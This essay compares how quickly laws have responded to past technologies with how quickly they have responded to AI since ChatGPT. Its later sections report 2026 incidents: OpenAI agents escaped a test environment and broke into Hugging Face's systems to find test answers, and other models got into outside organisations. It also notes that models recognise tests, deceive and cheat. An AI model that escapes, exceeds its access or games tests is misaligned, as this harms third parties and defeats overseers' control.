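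The law on computer crime also caught up suddenly. In 1983 a group of Milwaukee teenagers broke into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. Congress made some kinds of hacking a federal crime in October 1984 and broadened the law two years later. In Britain, two men got into Prince Philip's electronic mailbox, and prosecutors charged them with forgery because no law covered hacking. The House of Lords ruled in 1988 that this wasn't forgery, and Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act in 1990. However, stealing money with a computer had always been theft, so the law already covered some computer crime before these acts were passed.

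### Two drug disasters

Sulfanilamide was an effective treatment for streptococcal infections, and patients took it safely as a tablet or powder. In 1937 a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, wanted to sell it as a liquid. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then sent out 633 shipments. It didn't test for toxicity, and the law didn't require it to.

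On 11 October, doctors in Tulsa told the American Medical Association about several deaths. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) learned of them three days later and sent almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the drug. One of them recovered a bottle from a victim's grave, where the family had left his medicines, as was their custom. Inspectors and local officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons the company had made. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* puts the death toll at 105.

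The FDA could seize the drug only because of its name. "Elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't, so the label was misleading. As Ballentine notes, the agency would have had no authority if the company had called it a "solution".

President Roosevelt signed a law on 25 June 1938, just over eight months after the first reports of the deaths, that required manufacturers to show a drug was safe before they sold it. A bill to replace the weak 1906 act had already been stuck in Congress for five years, according to the FDA's *Part II*, a history of the 1938 act. The deaths led Congress to strengthen the bill's rules on drugs and pass it.

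The 1938 law limited the damage from thalidomide, a sedative that a West German company began selling in 1957. An American company applied to sell it in 1960, and an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the evidence of safety unconvincing. Under the law, an application took effect automatically unless the agency objected within a fixed time, so she kept asking for more data. In November 1961, after doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects, the German company withdrew it. Thousands of babies were born with malformations in Europe and elsewhere, but few in the United States.

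President Kennedy signed a stricter drug law on 10 October 1962, less than 11 months after thalidomide's withdrawal in Germany. Congress again had a bill ready, because Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, originally out of concern about high prices. The main new requirement was that companies prove a drug works, according to the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. This had little to do with why thalidomide was dangerous. But the law also ended automatic approval, so reviewers no longer had to keep finding objections to stop a drug.

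### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Some of them worried that a bacterium carrying a cancer gene might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University publicly asked scientists everywhere to pause the riskiest experiments. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to agree on safety measures, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976. That was 23 months after the group's request, and the technology had not hurt anyone by then.

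The NIH guidelines required stricter laboratory safeguards for more dangerous experiments. The NIH could enforce them without a new law by cutting off research funding, but the guidelines did not bind private companies.

The scientists also had a reason to move quickly. Berg later recalled a fear that public debate would bring "crippling restrictions", according to *Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, soon regretted supporting the pause and campaigned against any legislation. Congress considered several bills but passed none.

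In *CRISPR Democracy* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015), Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and law, and two colleagues argue that the scientists at Asilomar reached agreement partly by leaving out the difficult subjects. The organisers excluded biological weapons and ethics from the agenda, and the meeting did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms. Bitter disputes over genetically modified crops followed years later. The Asilomar rules worked well for the danger they covered. No known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA research, though that may be partly because the danger was smaller than scientists had feared.

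### Agreements between countries

International rules take longer because every country can refuse to join. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. But governments didn't agree on international cuts until the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, two years after British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica.

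The protocol at first required only that production of the main CFCs fall by half. It also required its members to review the science regularly, and it allowed them to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covered without ratifying a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to end production of the main CFCs. The ozone layer is now recovering, and scientists expect it to return to its 1980 state over most of the world by about 2040.

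The United States put its nuclear programme under civilian control within a year of the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, but international agreement took longer. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Countries did not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty until July 1968, by which time five had tested nuclear weapons.

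Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Today nine do. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty helped limit the number, but many countries also felt safe under American or Soviet protection. The treaty did not stop the arms race, and the existing nuclear powers kept their weapons.

### The dates side by side

| Technology | Starting point | Response | Lag | Another way to count |
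|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | Explosions on western rivers, 1816 | Effective US law, 1852 | 36 years | Under 3 months from the *Moselle* to the weak 1838 law |
| Aircraft | First flight, 1903 | US Air Commerce Act, 1926 | 22 years | 55 years to an independent agency |
| Cars | First American pedestrian death, 1899 | US safety act, 1966 | 67 years | 10 months from Nader's book |
| Computer crime | Telephone hacking, mid-1960s | Main US law, 1986 | About 20 years | About 1 year from the 1983 break-ins to a first law |
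| Sulfanilamide | First reports of deaths, October 1937 | US drug law, June 1938 | 8 months | 5 years from the original bill |
| Thalidomide | German withdrawal, November 1961 | US drug law, October 1962 | 11 months | 5 years from first sale |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists' call for a pause, July 1974 | NIH guidelines, June 1976 | 23 months | No federal law followed |
| CFCs | Scientific warning, June 1974 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 13 years | 4 years to the US spray-can ban |
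| Nuclear weapons | Hiroshima, August 1945 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, July 1968 | 23 years | 1 year to a US domestic law |

The fast and slow cases differ much less in the last column. Congress took 67 years to regulate the design of cars but ten months to respond to Nader, about as long as it took to respond to thalidomide. Legislatures seem to do little for most of a long lag, then act within about a year of an event they can't ignore.

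Even the fastest response would be slow compared with AI progress. If AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about fivefold in the eight months Congress took to respond to sulfanilamide, and more than 80-fold in the 23 months biologists took to respond to recombinant DNA.

### What made responses fast

Visible deaths speed up regulation most when they happen all at once. The historian Louis Hunter, quoted by Langlois and colleagues, thought that legislators cared less about total losses than about "the shock of individual disasters". This explains why about 100 deaths from one medicine changed the law within months, while tens of thousands of car deaths a year did not. But deaths are neither necessary nor sufficient for a quick response. Biologists wrote rules for recombinant DNA before it had killed anyone, while West Germany, where most of thalidomide's victims lived, didn't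 fully require companies to prove that new drugs were safe and effective until it passed a law in 1976.

An agency with existing powers can act before the legislature does. Kelsey needed no new law to withhold approval of thalidomide, and the NIH could attach conditions to its grants. But courts can block an agency from using those powers. The US Environmental Protection Agency got authority over dangerous chemicals in 1976 and spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, which it issued in 1989. A court overturned most of the ban two years later, and the agency didn't ban the last type of asbestos still in use until 2024.

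It is easier to make rules for a few producers than for thousands, but it also matters whether those producers want to replace their product. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and once it supported limits in 1986, the strongest opposition in America collapsed. DuPont expected to sell substitutes, which made its decision easier. Leaded petrol also had few producers, and chemists knew in the 1920s that alcohol could stop engines from knocking too. But the companies that made the lead additive did not want to replace a profitable product, and they paid for much of the research into its safety. Five workers who made the additive died at a New Jersey refinery in 1924, yet the American government allowed leaded petrol for ordinary cars until 1996.

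Industries sometimes ask for rules. Aviation leaders did in the 1920s, because they believed passengers wouldn't trust unregulated aeroplanes. Steamboat owners on the western rivers wanted the 1852 law to make the government pay for inspections. They also wanted it to license engineers, perhaps so a careful owner wouldn't lose business to one who hired cheap, unqualified men. Industry support is not essential, though, since Congress passed the car safety act over the carmakers' early opposition. Industry support can also weaken rules. At the steamboat owners' request, the 1852 law dropped a provision that had treated an explosion as evidence of negligence.

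Having a law already drafted when a disaster happens may be the most useful advantage. The drug laws of 1938 and 1962 passed quickly because most of the work on them was done before the disasters that prompted them. The Senate had also passed a steamboat bill before the *Moselle* exploded, but the resulting law was poor, so the quality of a draft depends on the knowledge behind it. Experts can sometimes write workable rules from scratch in two years, as they did for recombinant DNA, at least when a few hundred laboratories depend on the same source of funding.

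### Whether slower rules are better

Some lawyers think a lag is useful. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the law "must not chase" technology, however fast it moves, because legal restraint preserves freedom and equal justice. A Lawfare article on AI companions says policymakers are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long, because good rules come from experience.

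The 1838 steamboat law supports the case for waiting, as Congress rushed it through while people still disagreed about why boilers exploded. But Congress passed the 1938 drug law almost as fast after a disaster, and it remains the basis of American drug regulation. Its drafters had five years, mostly before the disaster, to learn from the failures of the 1906 act, and an experienced agency was ready to enforce the new law. Waiting can also cause harm that is easy to overlook when the victims are spread out. If Langlois and colleagues are right about the effect of the 1852 law, many steamboat passengers died because Congress had not required pressure tests in 1838.

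### Jasanoff's objection

In *Making Order*, Jasanoff (2007) rejects the idea that technology leads and law follows. She traces this "law lag" story to Ogburn and explains why it survives. Judges have to present new ideas as applications of old rules because people object if judges seem to be making law, whereas scientists win prizes for novelty. So law looks passive next to science, even when judges are being highly inventive.

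Jasanoff's best example is *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980), in which the US Supreme Court ruled that a scientist could patent a bacterium he had engineered to break down oil. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that refusing patents would no more stop scientists from exploring than King Canute could command the tides. This made the court sound like a bystander, although its ruling created a new kind of property and helped open the way for a biotechnology industry. In *Law, Science, and Technology*, she makes the wider point that rules on intellectual property and liability shape which inventions people develop.

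Lawmakers who believe that law must always lag behind technology have an excuse for acting late, and they may overlook their own part in creating the technology. Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm apply this argument to AI in *How the State Built This AI Moment* (The New Atlantis, 2023). They point out that governments had been promoting AI for years with national strategies, tax breaks and research money, including $140 million that the US National Science Foundation announced in May 2023 for seven research institutes. They think talk of catching up leaves out the question of which kinds of AI people want at all. Government money is a weak part of their case, since private investors put tens of billions of dollars into AI that year. But governments also decided what AI companies could do with personal data and who would pay for the harm.

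The history of steamboats supports Jasanoff up to a point. In March 1824 the Supreme Court struck down a monopoly on steamboat services in New York's waters, which let rival companies compete and so helped to create the traffic. After the explosion in New York harbour later that year, however, passengers waited another 28 years for effective inspections. Her argument is a good reason not to treat the lag as inevitable, but governments can help to build a technology and still respond late to the harm it does.

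Talk of a lag can also encourage reform. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) argues that the pacing problem forces governments to rethink how they regulate. Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian law professor, doubts that clever drafting can make a statute fit every future technology. She would prefer a legal system that keeps treating technologies fairly and effectively as they change.

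Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 set up an authority that licenses clinics and embryo research. Parliament passed it 12 years after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation, but before anyone knew how to make cloned human embryos. In 2003 the House of Lords ruled that the act covered those embryos too. *Law, ethics, and the human right to science* recommends the act as a case study against the stereotype that law is always late, because the act relies on a process rather than only on fixed rules.

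### The cases that histories leave out

Lists of regulatory lags mostly contain technologies that hurt people before governments regulated them. Adding cases where regulators acted early would make institutions look faster, but a disaster that a rule prevents usually gets little attention. Americans remember Frances Kelsey, the reviewer who refused to approve thalidomide, because the drug harmed babies elsewhere. Other reviewers may have stopped equally dangerous drugs that were never sold in any country. American regulators also banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973, three years before Concorde carried its first paying passengers. Countries agreed in 1967 not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and none is known to have done so.

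Leaving out technologies that nobody has regulated biases the list the other way. Suppose ten technologies cause harm, and governments regulate five of them after ten years each but still have not regulated the other five after 40. A historian who lists only completed responses gets an average lag of ten years. The average for all ten is at least 25 years, and that minimum rises with every year that the remaining five go unregulated.

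## How quickly institutions have responded to AI since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and most counts of how fast governments have responded to modern AI start from that day. ChatGPT was the first capable language model that very large numbers of people tried, so the date marks wide use rather than first harm. Governments responded much sooner than they had to steamboats or cars. Five responses came within 373 days, although no chatbot had caused a disaster like the *Moselle* explosion or thalidomide.

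| Day | Date | Response | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 30 March 2023 | Italy's order on ChatGPT | An emergency order to one company |
| 132 | 11 April 2023 | China's draft rules on generative AI | A text for public comment |
| 258 | 15 August 2023 | China's final rules take effect | Binding rules for public services |
| 334 | 30 October 2023 | US executive order on AI | Mostly instructions to federal agencies |
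| 373 | 8 December 2023 | EU AI Act | A political agreement on the text of a law |

These dates mark different kinds of response, so their order doesn't show who was quickest. China's April draft was not binding, and the law agreed in Brussels did not enter into force for almost another eight months. A fairer comparison is when developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, first had duties under binding rules written for them. That was day 258 in China, day 976 in the European Union and day 1,128 in California. The US Congress had passed no such law by the end of 2025.

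According to *China* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, China's April draft proposed extensive restrictions and the final text was more balanced. For example, the final rules exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public. A guest article for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, calls the final rules China's first binding regulation on generative AI. Chinese regulators could issue them without a vote in the legislature. They also had experience, having regulated recommendation algorithms since March 2022 and written rules on synthetic images, voices and text that are dated five days before ChatGPT came out. Part of their aim was political, since the rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The government already controlled what people could publish, so it had less to work out when generative AI appeared.

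### Why Italy acted first

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted under existing law. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users' details to other users. Ten days later the Garante's president signed an urgent order, which the other members ratified on 8 April, according to its follow-up order, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The March order temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. It took effect on receipt, and OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes.

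The Italian data protection authority got its power from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data whatever technology a company uses to process it. The regulation also allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, so OpenAI had good reason to cooperate. It offered a meeting on 3 April, and on 11 April the authority set nine conditions. OpenAI had until the end of the month to meet seven of them, including explaining how it trained models on personal data, letting people object, and asking users their age. ChatGPT was available in Italy again on 28 April.

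The 120 days do not include the time spent making the GDPR, which the European Commission proposed in January 2012 and which applied from May 2018. Much of the work behind the response was finished before the emergency, as with the American drug law of 1938.

Existing powers also limit what a regulator can ask for. The Garante could act because ChatGPT used personal data, so its conditions covered privacy notices, objections to data use and age checks. It had no comparable power to demand that OpenAI check whether a model could help a hacker. Even the first age check relied on users to give their true age, and OpenAI had until 30 September to start introducing a better one.

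The Garante did not fine OpenAI until November 2024, when it imposed a penalty of €15 million. The judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court in Rome, lists the alleged violations, which include failing to report the March 2023 breach and failing to establish a legal basis before training on personal data. The court suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, almost entirely on one procedural point, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors", which is slightly too harsh because the Garante also fined the maker of the chatbot Replika €5 million in 2025. Three years after the fastest response in the table, OpenAI had changed its notices and settings but owed no fine.

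Copyright law has cost an AI company far more. In August 2024 American authors sued Anthropic for copying their books. The following June a judge ruled that training on lawfully bought books was legal but that building a library of pirated ones was not. In September 2025, 13 months after the suit began, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. American copyright law sets damages of at least $750 for each work, so Anthropic could see that losing at trial might cost it much more than settling. The authors also didn't have to wait for a regulator to act.

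### The AI Act, from proposal to enforcement

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT was released, so Europe was early to address AI in general. The proposal sorted AI systems by what people use them for. It banned a few uses, such as governments scoring citizens on their behaviour, and set requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as choosing between job applicants or marking exams. It had no rules for a single model that could do all of these things.

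ChatGPT's release made it obvious that the original draft of the EU's AI Act had left out general-purpose models, and the negotiators added a chapter on them. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding rules with codes of conduct in November 2023, and the negotiators reached agreement only after three days of talks in December.

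The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A fixed threshold goes out of date as methods improve. If algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, by mid-2026 a developer could use about 10²⁴ operations to match a model trained with 10²⁵ in mid-2024. The drafters partly allowed for this by letting the Commission change the threshold, or designate individual models below it as posing systemic risk, without a new act.

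The act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, according to the European Commission. The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine their developers until 2 August 2026, five years and three months after the proposal. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists in the meantime. This one-year delay gave companies time to prepare and the Commission time to hire. In the same 12 months, AI time horizons grew between seven- and tenfold, depending on which of METR's recent doubling times is right.

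An incident in May 2026 exposed the weakness of this arrangement. OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of code. The Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not file the report the act requires, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). The duty to report already applied, but the Commission would not be able to fine a company for ignoring it until more than two months later.

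Only a small staff uses the new powers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). At the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, 40 of the 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. They oversee more than 30 developers.

The chapter that negotiators added last is already in force, but the rules at the centre of the original proposal have been delayed. Most duties on high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards companies need in order to comply weren't ready. The European Parliament and member states agreed in May 2026 to wait until December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The rules will therefore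 apply to an employer's hiring software more than six and a half years after the Commission first proposed them.

### American orders, vetoes and state laws

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 also relied on an existing power, using the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies report their safety tests if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its other provisions required federal agencies to write guidance, hire experts or study risks. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

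Governments can quickly make and cancel rules that don't need a vote in the legislature. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published limits on exports of AI chips to most of the world. The Trump administration withdrew them in May, two days before companies had to comply.

Congress has acted on a narrower harm with the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. The act gives websites 48 hours to remove an image after the victim asks. It came 901 days after ChatGPT's release, a slower response than the drug laws of 1938 and 1962, but it applies regardless of which program made the image.

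States have done more to regulate the developers of the most capable models. California's legislature passed a safety bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them. He asked a group of experts for advice, they reported in June 2025, and he signed a lighter law on 29 September 2025. Since January 2026, the law has required large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025 that gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

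Newsom's veto delayed legislation by a year, though critics of the first bill would say it led to a better law. The second law still has gaps that events have made clearer. It counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, although a model deceiving its developer to evade controls can also count.

Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in May 2024, but in 2025 it postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 after businesses objected.

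Federal politicians have also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar them from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't cancel a state law by order, but the threat of a lawsuit may discourage legislators from passing new ones. American companies can't be sure which AI rules will apply to them in two years, which gives them a reason to put off complying with any.

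### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. The dates are public, so we can measure how quickly each institution responded.

| Days from the start | Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 9–13 July | The agents attack |
| 7 | 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
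| 9–10 | 18–19 July | OpenAI's staff begin to see signs that their agents had escaped |
| 12 | 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| 24 | 2 August | The Commission's powers over general-purpose models begin |
| 48 | 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |
| 97 | 14 October | News of the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 148 | 4 December | News that formal investigations may open within weeks |

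The July dates come from *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), which relays a Reuters report on when OpenAI's staff noticed the attack. By then it had been over for about five days, so a regulator would have had nothing left to stop. In 1937, by contrast, FDA inspectors could still collect bottles of poisonous medicine from shops and homes.

OpenAI (2026) wrote on 29 July that it was working with METR and another research group, Redwood Research, on an independent assessment. OpenAI and the investigators published their reports on the same day in August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, while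 earlier accounts had suggested one or two. It took the public almost seven weeks to learn the size of the attack, which lasted less than a week. That is fast for a technical investigation, but METR could do it only because OpenAI gave it access.

The Commission had the legal power to demand answers but was slower. By 21 September it had sent general questions about security, outside testing and monitoring to more than 30 developers. OpenAI had also handed over documents voluntarily, as had Anthropic, whose model had got into three outside organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) first reported this. The panel of scientists held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on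 9 October, three months after the attack began, according to the Commission.

Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Five months is a short time for a case that could end in a fine of 3% of a company's yearly sales, and the companies are entitled to answer before anyone accuses them. But at METR's latest doubling time, AI time horizons have grown about 2.6-fold since the attack began, so any decision will concern models that their developers have already replaced.

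It is also unclear whether the act covers what happened. It exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers tests that go wrong. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the act is product law, built around when a company puts something on the market. The Commission answers that developers must manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, from the start of its main training run. The Commission's argument better fits the purpose of the rules, because a model that breaks into another company does the same damage whether or not it is on sale, but courts will decide whether the act's wording supports that argument.

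One of the Commission's main powers under the act is to restrict a model or have a company withdraw it from the market. That power is poorly suited to this case because OpenAI said in July that it had already deactivated the unreleased prototype involved, though it could still apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, another model in the attack, which did go on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a company can always say it has fixed the problem or switched to a different model. He would rather know which powers could prevent the next incident, and suggested that regulators might restrict models' internet access until a company has solved its safety problems.

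Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. As with steamboats and medicines, legislators started to write rules days after an incident, although this one had killed nobody. The incidents also led heads of AI companies to call for slower development.

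### Agreements between governments

The United States and China announced the beginnings of a joint response in September 2026, after a summit between their presidents. The US government said the two countries would hold talks on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The closest precedent is the hotline between Washington and Moscow, agreed in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline can stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, though it doesn't limit anyone's weapons. Such a mistake is a danger if an AI agent from one country breaks into computers in the other.

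The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included this, according to Voice of America. Governments can make unwritten promises quickly, but neither side can check later whether the other has broken them.

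On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, among them France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The Paris Call could still help with incidents like the July attack, which Hugging Face knew about before OpenAI did.

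Two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Countries agreed on the Montreal Protocol 13 years after the first scientific warning, and it covered a handful of chemicals that few companies made. An AI framework agreed within a year would probably have to begin as the protocol did, with modest duties and a procedure for tightening them.

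### A limit on scientific papers

Institutions outside government can often change their rules without a vote or a treaty. arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before other scientists have reviewed them, has volunteer moderators who check that submissions belong there. In October 2025, its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and opinion papers unless a journal or conference had already reviewed them, because AI had made both kinds of paper so easy to produce. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited every submitter to two papers a month.

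Monthly submissions to arXiv had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". arXiv called its author cap a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). But submissions rose to 42,152 in October, then a record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*.

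The figures can't show whether the limit failed, although the total rose 4.4%, compared with an average of about 3% a month over the previous two years. October is usually one of arXiv's busiest months, and the total might have been even higher without the limit. arXiv also wanted to protect its moderators from large numbers of thin papers, and the total doesn't show whether there were fewer of those.

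The limit will probably have only a small effect, however. Most researchers never post three papers in a month, so it doesn't affect them, and a team that writes many papers can have a different member submit each one. If AI lets a hundred thousand people each write one more paper a year, a limit per person won't stop the growth. arXiv could act within weeks because it needed nobody's permission, but it had to guess which rule would work. It may need several more attempts, and each will take at least a month or two to judge.

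### Rules on paper and changes in practice

Institutions were quick to make their first responses to AI. Italy acted within four months of ChatGPT's release and China had binding rules in less than nine, both faster than the biologists who wrote safety rules for recombinant DNA. New laws have taken between nine months and three years. Enforcement has been much weaker. A court overturned Italy's fine against OpenAI, and four years after ChatGPT's release, the European Commission has not yet opened a formal investigation under the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models.

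The effect on safety is the hardest to judge. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's. AI systems improve rapidly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so a government may easily act too early or wait too long. In the year before the report, the length of programming tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew from under ten minutes of human work to about half an hour. At that rate, several such changes would occur before a law that takes three years began to apply.

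Bengio and colleagues also found that safety tests before release had become less reliable, because models more often recognise when they are being tested. The new laws mostly require companies to test their models and report the results, so a developer can comply fully and still not know how its model will behave in use.

Company practice has changed without much legal pressure. In 2025, when most such measures were voluntary, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models. Several of those plans are now binding to some degree, because California and the EU require large developers to write them down and follow them. Defenders of the lawmakers can fairly say that good regulation often starts by requiring all companies to do what the better ones already do. But OpenAI had such a plan in July 2026, and it did not prevent the company's agents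 from escaping.

California may provide the first public evidence on whether developers report their failures. From January 2027, the state's emergency office must publish a yearly summary of the critical incidents companies report to it.

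## The case for slowing AI so that institutions can keep up

Halving the speed of AI progress would help a regulator as much as doubling the regulator's own speed. Slowing AI may be simpler, because a handful of companies build the most capable models, while thousands of agencies, courts, schools and hospitals would have to speed up.

### From a pause to a slower pace

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said developers and outside experts should use the time to agree on safety rules, and governments should impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own AI company that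 July.

In June 2026 Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing AI development. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opens *Policy on the AI Exponential* by comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who needs a full day to say hello to another tree while an army cuts down his forest.

The next month, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), among them Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and they said every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, added that slowing would work only if it were international and that a bad version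 could make things worse.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and said that companies must improve their most capable models more slowly, without stopping development. Parekh (2026) recounts in *AI*, a post in his technology newsletter, that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed and Washington called it a hoax.

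On 30 November Amodei proposed a law and announced steps that Anthropic would take without one. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. He recommends a pause of 60 to 90 days for the law (Reuters, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei called this a substantial concession, because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead their Chinese rivals by more than six to 12 months (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

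### What the extra time would be for

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say how to use the time. That year's models could not act coherently in the world and had little ability to deceive or hack. He compares studying their alignment (whether an AI system behaves as people intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do deceive, cheat and break into computers, so researchers can examine real failures and test remedies.

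He gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI helps to build it. The second is that he worries that within six to 12 months, agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent that time on alignment.

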